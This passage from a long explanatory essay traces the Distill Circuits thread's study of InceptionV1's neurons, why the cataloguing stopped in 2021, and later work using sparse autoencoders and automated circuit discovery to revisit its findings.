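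This is probably the most damaging result for the catalogue's quick labels, because the images that activate a neuron most strongly may reveal little about the activations that make up most of its firing. It does less damage to the account of 3b:379, the only curve neuron for which Cammarata had labelled images from the whole range of activation.

Cost is now less of an obstacle to such checks. *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2025 study of how to score descriptions of neurons, chose images for human raters by importance sampling, which concentrates on the images that affect the score most. This and other savings cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720. Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations was the best of the five description methods it compared.

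Maximal images also leave out whatever stops a neuron from firing. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, with 3b:379 as their main example. They separately added up the positive and negative contributions the neuron receives from the previous layer. A patch of plain colour might contribute almost nothing of either kind, while another patch contributes +300 and −320. The neuron stays silent for both, but inhibition prevents it from firing by mistake only in the second case. They called images of the second kind "maximally tense".

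Their results agree with the thread's description of the neuron. The photographs that most inhibited 3b:379 showed curves facing the opposite way. Some tense photographs had a curve of the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another. Others, in which excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, were harder to interpret.

Hamblin and colleagues then tested whether 48 people could guess what inhibits a feature after seeing six images that excite it. They used groups of similar activations, rather than single neurons, as features. People could pick out another exciting image in all three layers tested. They were significantly worse at finding the inhibiting image in mixed4a and mixed5a than in conv2d0, where the inhibiting image is often the exciting pattern with its colours reversed.

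In deeper layers, the same photographs of dogs' faces, birds or emergency vehicles produced large positive and negative contributions to most of the features sampled. Hamblin and colleagues suspected superposition, with negative weights cancelling the interference between features that share neurons. If so, a negative weight in these layers need not mean that one feature is evidence against another. Interpreting negative weights as evidence against a feature works well for opposing curves, but is less secure for the mutual suppression in the dog-head circuit.

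### Which findings outsiders have repeated

The human tests apply to the thread's tools in general, and none rechecked the catalogue label by label. Other researchers did work closer to individual essays, but they usually studied related questions instead of repeating the original measurements.

| Essay | Outside work | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| *Curve Detectors* | Gorton; Hamblin and colleagues | Repeated the drawings test, and re-examined 3b:379, in the same network |
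| *Curve Circuits* | *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Found a similar circuit in a different kind of network |
| *Zoom In* (dog heads) | Bozoukov | Found one similar circuit in the same network |
| *Branch Specialization* | Gorton; Bozoukov | Partly agreed, in the same network |
| *High-Low Frequency Detectors* | Ding and colleagues | Found related cells in mice |
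| *Weight Banding* | Islam and colleagues | Showed that position can survive pooling, without testing for stripes |

*Curve Detectors* has the strongest support. Gorton found extra curve features, which weaken the claim that the ten neurons form a complete family but not the claim that each one detects curves.

The evidence for the curve circuit comes from a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers of the kind InceptionV1 uses. In the transformer, colour-contrast features combine into a line detector in the next layer. Line detectors then combine into a curve detector, and curve and line detectors together form a detector for the upper half of a curve. This supports universality, because a very different network developed a similar sequence of parts. It does not test the group's handwritten weights, which would require rebuilding them and comparing their responses with InceptionV1's.

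Bozoukov found signs that the 5×5 branches of successive layers connect to one another. The mixed4b features for left-facing and right-facing animals lay mainly in the 5×5 branch. They led through mixed4c to mixed4d features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs, which also drew most heavily on the 5×5 branch. The Distill group had described branch specialization one layer at a time, so such a chain would extend its finding, but Bozoukov traced only one.

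Fel and colleagues accepted in 2026 that the curve neurons respond as the thread described, but disputed that each neuron is a separate feature. Their method allowed features to have several dimensions, and one such feature stayed active for curves at every orientation. It also explained why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. If θ is the curve's angle, the feature has one component that varies as cos θ and another that varies as cos 2θ. Turning the curve by 180 degrees adds 360 degrees to 2θ, so a neuron that depends only on the cos 2θ component responds equally to both curves.

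So the dispute has moved from whether the pictures are accurate to what the basic unit is. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, judges that work on mechanisms now comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than the visualization-led research they criticised did. It rates many of the hypotheses in this work as weakly to moderately falsifiable, and argues that stronger ones need a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for failure.

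## Why the cataloguing stopped in 2021

The group published nine essays in thirteen months and added nothing to the thread after 8 April 2021. Outside researchers tested its methods but did not extend its catalogue. The essays explain two families of neurons in detail, the ten curve detectors and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors, and sort the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into rough groups. Those 1,056 are about a tenth of the network's neurons by the group's count of 10,000, or 18 per cent of the 5,808 in the main layers. For the seven layers from mixed4a to mixed5b, the thread has a few worked examples, such as the dog-head circuit, but no catalogue.

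The group had planned much more than this.

| What the group announced | What it published |
|---|---|
| Overviews of all the features it understood | The first five layers |
| Three articles on curve neurons, covering their behaviour, their circuits and a comparison across networks | The first two |
| A full study of the dog-head circuit, with tests that edit the weights | One more diagram of part of the circuit, in December 2020 |
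| Work by Stefan Sietzen, who gave detailed feedback on the Slack channel | Nothing under his name |
| Methods for tracing influence across several layers | A few sentences in *Visualizing Weights* |
| Follow-up experiments on weight banding | A list of ideas |

The missing comparison of curve neurons is probably the most serious gap. The third curve article would have been the natural place to improve on the evidence for universality that Olah and colleagues had called anecdotal. Without that article, the thread's best evidence for universality is the short comparison of four networks in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*.

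The thread also lacked methods for handling the cancellation that can hide a connection when weights are multiplied across several layers. Voss and her co-authors suggested either calculating the strongest influence one neuron could have on another, or collecting the influences over many images and sorting them into a few typical cases. They left both for a future article.

None of the nine essays announces an end to the thread or gives a reason for one. Members wrote about several obstacles during the work, and bylines and public notices show who left and when. How much each obstacle or departure contributed to the stop can only be inferred.

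### One neuron with several meanings

In his June 2020 slides, Olah divided reverse engineering a network into two hard steps. Researchers must correctly understand all the neurons, and then the weights that connect them.

Neuron 4e:55 is the group's standard example of a neuron that blocks the first step. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One might look for something these have in common, such as a rounded, shiny shape, but Olah and colleagues rejected this. The optimized images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognisable as itself. They called such neurons polysemantic. (Researchers reopened the case of 4e:55 in 2026.)

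A polysemantic neuron can be described by listing its meanings, but its weights are harder to interpret. Suppose that 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, connects with a weight of +2 to a later neuron that responds to car grilles and cat paws. The weight might exist because car fronts are evidence of grilles, or because cat legs are evidence of paws. It also makes a cat's face excite a detector of grilles, which may be an accident that some other weight corrects. Three meanings on one side and two on the other give six possible connections, all sharing one weight. With five meanings on each side there are 25, and nobody can examine them separately. A chain of three neurons with five meanings each has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 routes through it.

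The group's explanation for polysemantic neurons came from a circuit for cars. One neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its convolutional window and car windows at the top. Voss and her co-authors showed this by optimizing one image for each position in the grid of weights, which produced images of windows above images of wheels. In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, instead of another dedicated car neuron.

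In InceptionV1, one layer has a neuron that detects only cars, and the next layer mixes its signal with others. According to "Zoom In", this order matters because mixed neurons might be an unavoidable result of a muddled computation if the network had never separated cars from dogs. The paper calls the mixing superposition and suggests that it lets a network represent a feature without giving it a neuron of its own, which saves neurons for more important tasks.

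In a layer of 100 neurons, at most 100 directions can be at right angles to one another, and only features on such directions avoid interfering with each other. If a little interference is acceptable, far more directions fit, and their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

A later layer could recover the car. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons that each detect a different dog feature, and a car of strength 10 adds 1 to each neuron's output. A car neuron in the next layer has a weight of 0.1 from each of these neurons and a bias of −2.

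| Photograph | Outputs of the 100 neurons | Weighted sum | Car neuron after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car | 1 from every neuron | 10 | 8 |
| One dog feature | 10 from one neuron, 0 from the rest | 1 | 0 |
| Ten dog features at once | 10 from ten neurons, 0 from the rest | 10 | 8 |

The layer now stores 101 features in 100 neurons. A car barely affects the dog detectors, since it raises each by 1, while the detector's own feature raises it by 10. But in the last row, many dog features appear together and trigger a false detection of a car. The arrangement therefore works only when few of the features that share neurons appear at once. Olah and colleagues made the same point about the real network, where the dog feature can be recovered as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

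The evidence for superposition was thin in 2020. "Zoom In" described one circuit, in which a car feature is spread across dog neurons, and did not report how much of the car signal passed through them. It also did not test whether this mixing saves neurons, for example by training a wider network to see if it mixes less. It is a theorem that a high-dimensional space can hold many more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions, but the claim that InceptionV1 exploits this was a hypothesis.

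The Circuits researchers hoped either to "unfold" a network into a larger one in which each neuron has a single meaning, or to train networks that never develop polysemantic neurons. The thread contains no attempt at either, and researchers had no practical tool for unfolding until they developed sparse autoencoders. *Visualizing Weights* also mentions the hope of training networks with few non-zero weights, though Voss and her co-authors thought it speculative whether findings from such networks would apply to ordinary ones.

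Polysemantic neurons do not explain well why the cataloguing stopped in April 2021, because the group described the problem in its first essay and then published eight more. They better explain why the catalogue ends where it does in the network. Both families that the group studied closely are in mixed3a and mixed3b, where many neurons still have a single simple description. Cars are mixed with dogs in mixed4d, and 4e:55 is one layer later. A neuron-by-neuron catalogue of these later layers would have included more and more neurons like 4e:55, and the weights between them would have been harder to read.

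### Months for ten neurons

The group expected to spend a week studying the curve family, but it took months. If three months for ten neurons were the normal rate, cataloguing the remaining 9,000 or so neurons would take one team 225 years.

That calculation is unfair to the group, which never intended to study every neuron so closely. At five minutes per neuron, closer to the time many in the catalogue received, the same 9,000 would take one person 750 hours, or about 19 working weeks. Labour is therefore a good explanation for the lack of further studies like the one on curves, but a poor one for the lack of a rough catalogue of mixed4a. According to Olah, the group already understood about 3,000 neurons well by June 2020, nearly three times as many as it catalogued in print.

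Writing may have been the bottleneck. The group published the thread's first three essays by June 2020, nothing more until December, and then six essays in four months. Most of those six report things that members had known for some time, such as the high-low frequency detectors, which were already in the opening essay, and the handwritten curve circuit, which Olah had shown seven months before *Curve Circuits* appeared. *Visualizing Weights* grew out of a document Olah had written to explain the group's techniques. Voss then prepared it for Distill and redid its diagrams.

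Distill-style articles, with their interactive figures, took a lot of effort to produce. Distill's editors wrote in 2021 that they had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early submission, as much work as writing a short article of their own. A taxonomy of mixed4a in the same style would have been a large project and would have offered little new to readers who had already seen the first five layers. That last point is an inference, since no member of the group gave it as a reason.

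### Small circuits in an old network

In *Weight Banding*, the last essay of the thread, Petrov, Voss and colleagues wrote: "One of the major limitations of circuits has been how small-scale it is." This is the thread's most direct criticism of the programme by its own members.

Olah and colleagues had hoped from the start to build up from small circuits to larger statements. Their intermediate step was circuit motifs, a term from the study of gene networks for patterns that recur in many places. Their three examples from InceptionV1 were equivariance, unioning over cases and superposition. A biologist who understands a motif has a head start on every circuit that contains it, and they suspected that motifs might matter more in the long run than individual circuits. But they wanted a solid foundation of well-understood circuits first. The two essays of April 2021 moved on to whole layers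 and branches before that foundation was in place, and presented larger structures as a way to a higher-level account of the network.

The scale of newer models was also a problem. InceptionV1 was six years old when the thread began, and language models were growing quickly. Even if universality held among vision networks, researchers would probably have learned little about language models from a finished catalogue. In his 2021 interview with Rob Wiblin, Olah explained why he thought researchers had to work with the largest models. By then he worked at a company that was building them.

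### Who left, and what happened to Distill

The opening essay, published in March 2020, listed all six of its authors at OpenAI. The essay on equivariance by Olah and colleagues, published on 8 December, gave no affiliation for Ludwig Schubert. Three months later, several members of the group published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), a study of a newer network. It listed Shan Carter at Observable and gave no affiliation for Olah or Schubert. Of the original six, only Cammarata, Goh and Petrov were still listed at OpenAI. Voss, who had joined the thread later, was also listed there.

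Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 until 2020, according to Fortune (2026). He became a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company started by people who had left OpenAI. The Financial Times reported on 28 May 2021, in a passage included in Andy Matuschak's notes *Anthropic AI*, that two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Anthropic announced the same day that it had raised $124 million to build more reliable general AI systems. Neither statement concerns InceptionV1, and a disagreement about corporate direction is not evidence that the group had lost faith in circuits.

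The essays did not stop as soon as people left, and five of the nine appeared in 2021. Olah drafted *Visualizing Weights*, ran some of the experiments for *Branch Specialization* and helped edit *Weight Banding*. But the thread had depended heavily on him. He began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, two years before the first essay, and the catalogue had grown out of his own project. Once he had another employer with its own models, nobody who remained had the same personal stake in finishing it. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits the dates better than any of the technical obstacles do.

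The project might have continued without its founders if more outsiders had contributed research. Hundreds of people were on the Slack channel, but only two from outside the core group, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, are credited as authors. The thread's own code ran on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and they contributed a software notebook that let users of its rival PyTorch draw the same pictures of weights. Nolan and Hawes wrote the only published commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. Other members read drafts and sent remarks, which improved the essays but added no neurons to the catalogue.

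Distill paused on 2 July 2021. Olah and Cammarata were two of the four people who drafted the announcement, so they shared in the editors' exhaustion. The editors had founded Distill on the theory that a journal would win academic credit for unusual formats, but they no longer believed it. They thought liberal institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones were not swayed by Distill's existence.

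The editors also described conflicts between their roles. An editor might spend weeks coaching an author and then have to reject the article. Because few people wanted to write this kind of article, many of the authors were editors, and critics cited this as a sign of corruption. The journal had therefore avoided publishing several articles by its editors that it considered valuable. The editors did not name these articles, so there is no way to tell whether any belonged to the thread.

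Distill's one-year pause came almost three months after the last essay and explicitly allowed existing threads to continue, so it cannot have caused the stop in April. It did make a restart less likely, and it became permanent in practice. Distill now describes itself as a journal that operated from 2016 to 2021 and is on "indefinite hiatus".

### From InceptionV1 to CLIP and language models

By March 2021 the group's attention had moved to CLIP, a vision network that OpenAI had trained on images together with text. Goh and his co-authors published a study of it on 4 March. Seven of the eight authors were members of the Circuits thread, and the eighth, Alec Radford, had developed CLIP. The study came out a month before the thread's last two essays, so the work on CLIP and InceptionV1 overlapped for a time.

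Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to a single idea in several forms. Goh and Petrov first noticed one for Spider-Man while looking through dataset examples. Others responded to public figures or fictional characters. The researchers compared them to cells that neuroscientists had reported in the human brain in 2005, one of which responded to the actress Halle Berry. Goh, the lead researcher, said in Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) that a majority of CLIP's neurons showed some sign of responding to a concept across photographs, sketches and text.

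The methods came from the thread. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to plot what several neurons responded to at each level of activation, about twice as many as he had labelled for the curve neuron 3b:379. He found that negative values before the ReLU were often interpretable, as they had been for curves. He also found that the behaviour of some neurons changed abruptly between medium and strong activations, so a label based on the images that activated a neuron most strongly could be wrong for the others. Petrov and Goh added CLIP to Microscope, which gave its neurons public pages like those for InceptionV1's neurons.

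Goh built a search method that made CLIP's neurons easier to find, and the group studied the kinds that seemed most interesting, such as neurons for emotions and for regions of the world, rather than going through the network layer by layer. Radford had noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he suggested attacking it with written words. Voss confirmed that text in a picture could make the network misclassify the picture. This result was of immediate practical use, and it showed more directly than anything in the thread why a person who uses a network might want to know what its neurons detect.

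In December 2021, Olah and his new colleagues at Anthropic published the first paper of a successor, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, to investigate whether researchers could turn transformer language models into programs that people can understand. The new thread credits the Distill thread as its inspiration and gives Distill's hiatus as the reason for publishing on its own website. It also dates the original thread from March 2020 to April 2021, which is the nearest thing to a formal announcement that the work on InceptionV1 was over.

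Researchers were still explaining networks through features and the weights between them years after the cataloguing stopped. By spring 2025, Anthropic was tracing the steps by which its production model Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to a prompt. When the researchers moved to language models, they did not continue the plan to account for one whole network, neuron by neuron. Language models had far more neurons than InceptionV1 and also had the problem of features sharing neurons.

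## Sparse autoencoders return to InceptionV1, 2022 to 2025

At Anthropic, Olah's new colleagues studied superposition directly. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues built toy models of it, using tiny networks and artificial inputs so that they knew in advance which features the networks ought to store. When each feature appeared rarely, the networks stored more features than they had neurons, with some interference between features. The toy models showed that training can produce superposition, but not that it had done so in InceptionV1.

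The remedy came from earlier research on vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field used an algorithm to represent photographs of nature with as few active elements as possible, and the elements it learned resembled the cells that detect edges in the visual cortex. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, call this an early observation of superposition under a different name. In 2023 two groups applied the same idea to small language models, using a second network called a sparse autoencoder, and found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, among others. One of the groups, at Anthropic, included Olah and Carter. Goh, still at OpenAI, worked on the larger autoencoders that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) described in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Half of the people who wrote *Zoom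 In* therefore worked on sparse autoencoders, but they used them on language models.

### Rewriting one activation

A sparse autoencoder takes x, the list of a layer's outputs at one position, and turns it into a longer list z of feature values, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the original list by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard objective, which training makes as small as possible on average over many activations:

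L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σⱼ |zⱼ|

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term adds up the sizes of the feature values, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for dogs and one for cats, and cars excite both in the ratio 3 to 4. An autoencoder for this layer has three features, with directions dog (1, 0), cat (0, 1) and car (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a car produces the activation (3, 4), and λ is 0.1.

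| Feature values | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 3, cat 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Car 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Car 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Two of the descriptions are perfect, and the penalty is lower for the one that uses a single feature. The autoencoder has to find that description in one step, z = ReLU(Wx + b). For the car feature, weights of 3 and 4 with a bias of −20 give 9 + 16 − 20 = 5 on the car activation (3, 4). On the dog activation (5, 0) they give 15 − 20 = −5, which the ReLU sets to 0. For the dog feature, weights of 1 and −1 give 5 on the dog activation and −1 on the car activation, which the ReLU also sets to 0.

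A photograph with a dog of strength 3 and a cat of strength 4 would produce the same activation, and the autoencoder would decode it as a car. The method, like superposition, therefore depends on such coincidences being rare.

### The missing curve detectors

In 2024 Gorton, then at the San Francisco company Cellware Labs, applied sparse autoencoders to the five layers of the 2020 catalogue. Lucent, a PyTorch library for drawing feature visualizations, had introduced small differences into its copy of InceptionV1 that significantly changed the network's behaviour. Gorton corrected these differences in order to apply the autoencoders to the same network the thread had studied.

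To save computation, the autoencoders for the two mixed layers read only one branch each.

| Layer | Neurons read | Features per neuron | Features | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3a | 128 (3×3 branch) | 8 | 1,024 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| mixed3b | 96 (5×5 branch) | 8 | 768 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

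Gorton trained the sparse autoencoders on 5 billion activations from ImageNet photographs. Most positions in a photograph, such as plain background, barely activate a layer, so Gorton sampled ten positions per image and favoured those with large activations. To interpret a feature, Gorton looked at photographs from ten equal bands between zero and its highest activation, to avoid judging it only by the images that activate it most.

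The clearest gains were on neurons that the catalogue had failed to classify. The autoencoder divided one of these, neuron 44 of conv2d1, into features for brightness gradients at several angles, for colour contrast and for edges. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur at the same angle, which refines the catalogue's label.

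Some curve features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded at orientations where no neuron did. Gorton also examined 3b:359, one of the double curve detectors that the group had used to explain part of the gaps in the family. It split into a single curve feature for each of its two orientations and a leftover double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with a higher λ. As λ rose, the double curve's highest activation fell and those of the two single curves grew. The trend fits the idea that 3b:359 carries two separate features, but it also means that the autoencoder's results depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

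Gorton called the work "a very early report" and gave examples without counting how many features were interpretable. The paper also doesn't follow the new curve features into mixed4a to check whether the network uses them. This matters because an autoencoder can make a feature for a new orientation by combining two existing neurons. Suppose curve neurons A and B prefer orientations 40 degrees apart, and each outputs 10 at its own orientation, 6 at 20 degrees away and 0 at 40 degrees. Their sum is 10 at A's orientation, 12 halfway and 10 at B's. Adding a bias of −10 gives a feature that fires halfway between them but not at either neuron's preferred orientation. Such a feature would be a real direction in the layer, and later neurons could use it, but a tuning curve can't show whether any of them do.

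### Families without a human sorter

The Circuits researchers sorted the catalogue's neurons into families by eye, and they wondered whether the groups were real. A few months after the curve study, Gorton tried to find families in mixed3b automatically in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024).

A group crosscoder is an autoencoder that has to predict how a layer would respond to transformed copies of an image. Gorton rotated each photograph to 16 angles and made a mirrored version of each, 32 copies in all. The crosscoder read the layer's response at one point of the original photograph and had to predict the response at the matching point in every copy. Each feature therefore comes with 32 blocks of numbers, one per copy, and rotating a feature means moving its blocks around the circle. Two features belong together if one closely matches the other after some rotation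 or flip:

S(i, j) = the largest cosine similarity between fᵢ and g(fⱼ), over all 32 transformations g

Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Gorton drew a map that placed similar features close together, and they formed clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits thread described in 2020. One cluster, "divots and corners", changed gradually from rounded shapes to angular ones. On a map made with an ordinary autoencoder trained on the same layer, the clusters were much less clearly separated.

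The blocks also show each feature's symmetry. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature matched itself after 180 degrees, as expected from their shapes. This is good evidence for the equivariance that the group had described by inspection, because the crosscoder had no labels identifying curves. It is weaker evidence for the exact list of families, because the distances used to draw the map ignore rotation, which pulls rotated copies together, and a person still had to name the clusters.

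### How many curve features there are

An autoencoder with more features will usually find more curve detectors, so any count of them is suspect. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points around a circle, which has only two dimensions. With 4, 8 and then 24 features, the autoencoders divided the circle into narrower and narrower slices, because each slice lowered the loss a little. Curve orientations also form a circle, so autoencoders could divide them in the same way.

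In the worst case they simulated, a single common manifold (a continuous family of values, like the circle) took up most of an autoencoder's capacity, so one with 100 million features discovered only 3 million distinct things. But when the points also varied in strength, as real activations do, their autoencoders stopped adding slices at about two features per dimension. They left open which case describes real networks.

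In an autoencoder with 7,680 features trained on all 480 neurons of mixed3b, a meaningful fraction of the features pointed almost the same way as their nearest neighbour. Such pairs were rare in autoencoders trained on language models. The paired features in InceptionV1 could represent neighbouring parts of something continuous, or they could be duplicates, because the sparsity penalty is the same whether one feature has the value 5 or two copies have 2.5 each.

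In 2026, Fel and colleagues argued that the long list of curve features comes from the sparse autoencoder, not from the network. They allowed a single feature to be a block of 16 directions, then measured how the block's contribution changed across synthetic curves drawn at every angle. Three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. The largest (59 per cent) repeats every 360 degrees, the second (18 per cent) every 180 degrees, and the third (12 per cent) every 120 degrees.

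Fel and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data, where it recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variation in each hidden feature, while an ordinary autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent. That comparison favours the block method, because they generated the data from the assumption behind that method. The concentration in three patterns is more persuasive, because a block with 16 free dimensions could have spread its variation much more evenly. If Fel and colleagues are right, the layer represents every orientation, including those that the ten neurons miss.

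### Branches in the middle layers

Gorton had trained autoencoders on one branch at a time, assuming that each feature would be in the branch with the most suitable window. Autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b showed that this was wrong for many features. The most specialized feature had about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and others had almost none there. The single-branch autoencoders must therefore have missed some features, although the ones they found remain valid. Preliminary results for mixed4e looked similar, while in mixed5b only a small fraction of features were specific to the 5×5 branch.

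In 2025 Bozoukov studied the layers the thread had never catalogued, mixed4a to mixed4e. In ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on these layers, many features never activate. The same problem occurred in an autoencoder for a language model, where only 12 million of 34 million features were in use. Bozoukov instead used the k-sparse design that Gao and colleagues had tested at scale, which drops the sparsity penalty, keeps the 32 largest feature values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Each autoencoder read a whole layer, had 16 features per neuron and trained on about a billion activations, taken from the ten most active positions in each photograph.

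In mixed4a, features in the 5×5 branch responded to complex geometric shapes, as the Distill group had guessed from browsing the neurons. In mixed4b they responded to animals in particular poses or positions, in mixed4c to a mixture of poses and general animal features, and in mixed4d and mixed4e to particular species. A 1×1 branch of mixed4d held much of the weight of colour features.

Bozoukov calls one mixed4c feature specialized because about 40 per cent of its norm, the length of its direction, lies in the 5×5 branch. That branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, or 12.5 per cent. The paper doesn't specify whether the 40 per cent is a ratio of lengths or of squared lengths. A feature spread evenly over all 512 neurons would have √(64/512), or 35 per cent, of its length in the branch, so if the figure is a ratio of lengths, the feature is barely specialized. If it is a ratio of squared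 lengths, the feature is about three times as concentrated in the branch as an even spread would make it. In mixed3b, an even spread would put 45 per cent of a feature's length, or 20 per cent of its squared length, in the 5×5 branch, so Gorton's 80 per cent shows clear specialization by either measure.

Bozoukov gave a few examples per layer and no taxonomy. The examples extend the catalogue to new parts of the network and make it plausible that branches specialize throughout its middle layers, but nobody could yet use them to look up what a given part of mixed4c does.

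### Circuits found by algorithm

Researchers also automated the other half of the thread's work, tracing connections. The Circuits group had mostly ranked connections by the size of their weights, but a large weight from a neuron that rarely fires may matter less than a small one from a neuron that fires constantly. Later methods took account of this.

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* scores each connection by how much it affects a chosen neuron on real images, then deletes those with the lowest scores. On 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including InceptionV1, this preserved the neurons' responses better than keeping the largest weights did. One AlexNet neuron had 12,864 small grids of weights leading to it. The pruned version kept only 13, few enough to show the whole circuit from pixels to neuron in one diagram, and its responses remained highly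 correlated with the original's. Some other neurons lost their behaviour quickly as connections were removed. For a neuron that responded to both terriers and metal, pruning separately on each group of photographs produced two different subcircuits.

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) revisited the thread's car circuit in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*. Their score multiplies a neuron's output by the effect that a small change in it has on a neuron in the next layer. A neuron that outputs 30 with an effect of 0.2 scores 6, while one that outputs 2 with an effect of 1 scores only 2, despite its stronger connection. The algorithm picks the few highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then sweeps back and forth through the layers, updating its choices until they stop changing.

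They ran it on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. It returned all four neurons of the original circuit, which are the car detector 4c:447 and its three inputs in mixed4b, for windows, wheels and car bodies. It also returned other car-selective neurons in every layer it searched, so the circuit the thread had found was correct but incomplete.

In a second experiment, Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two objects, with labels such as "tabby-pajama". They then cut the links between the first two layers of a supposed tabby circuit and measured how badly the network did on every label containing a tabby. Cutting circuits chosen by weight size, as in the thread's procedure, had a negligible effect, about the same as cutting random ones. Cutting the circuits found by their own method did much more damage, and only to labels containing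 the circuit's object. With the sports car circuit cut, a network shown a sports car beside a loafer was roughly equally likely to choose any label that contained a loafer.

The test covers the last three layers of a retrained network, so it provides little evidence about curves, where the group had also confirmed its interpretation by setting the weights by hand. It is relevant to the catalogue's lists of each neuron's 50 strongest connections, which rank connections by weight alone.

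The same method had a practical use in CLIP, a network that could misclassify images because of text written in them. Removing a circuit that reads text, which meant cutting 6 per cent of the connections in one layer, raised accuracy on photographs of traffic lights with misleading captions from 3 to 87 per cent. The test set was small and covered only traffic lights.

Some of the new methods use units other than neurons. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, discover concepts without supervision and estimate the strength of the links between them across layers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) argues that such concepts do not match the network's own structure, which makes it hard to locate exactly where one arises.

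The largest study of this kind, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, examined vision transformers. Its researchers labelled about 6,600 autoencoder features by hand, 200 per layer in three networks, several times the size of the 2020 catalogue. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features more interpretable than single neurons at every layer. The curve features in the second layer of one network together cover every angle. The researchers also measured faithfulness, the share of the network's evidence for its answer that a circuit reproduces on its own, averaged over circuits of different sizes. For one transformer, circuits of features scored 94 per cent, circuits of neurons 61 per cent and random circuits of features 30 per cent.

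### Doubts about the tool

In 2026 Cammarata argued that InceptionV1 had never needed a tool like the sparse autoencoder. By then, critics had also questioned whether the features autoencoders find are really in the network. Good reconstruction is poor evidence that they are. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Bozoukov used TopK, while Gorton's early study used an older type that Korznikov and colleagues did not test.

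They also compared normally trained autoencoders on real language models with the best of a set of deliberately weakened ones. In the weakened autoencoders, they fixed one part at random values or let the directions move only slightly from a random start.

| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
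| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Heap and colleagues trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on language models with randomized weights. The features often got interpretability scores close to those from trained models, and the gap was narrower for larger models. A high score therefore can't by itself show that the network learned a feature. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the input, which random layers largely preserve. However, features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as abstract features should, while those in random models stayed tied to one word or a few.

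Neither study looked at images, and Gorton and Bozoukov did not run a random baseline on InceptionV1. Photographs contain plenty of edges and textures that a random convolution would also preserve, so a plausible-looking feature in conv2d1 proves little. The evidence for the curve features is stronger, because Gorton tested them on drawings with controlled angles and many of them coincide with neurons whose weights the thread had traced back to the pixels. Bozoukov's animal features rest on photographs, optimized images and one circuit traced by deleting activity. Training an autoencoder on an untrained copy of InceptionV1 would be an easy way to find out how many of them depend on training.

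## The 2026 dispute over whether the neurons were readable after all

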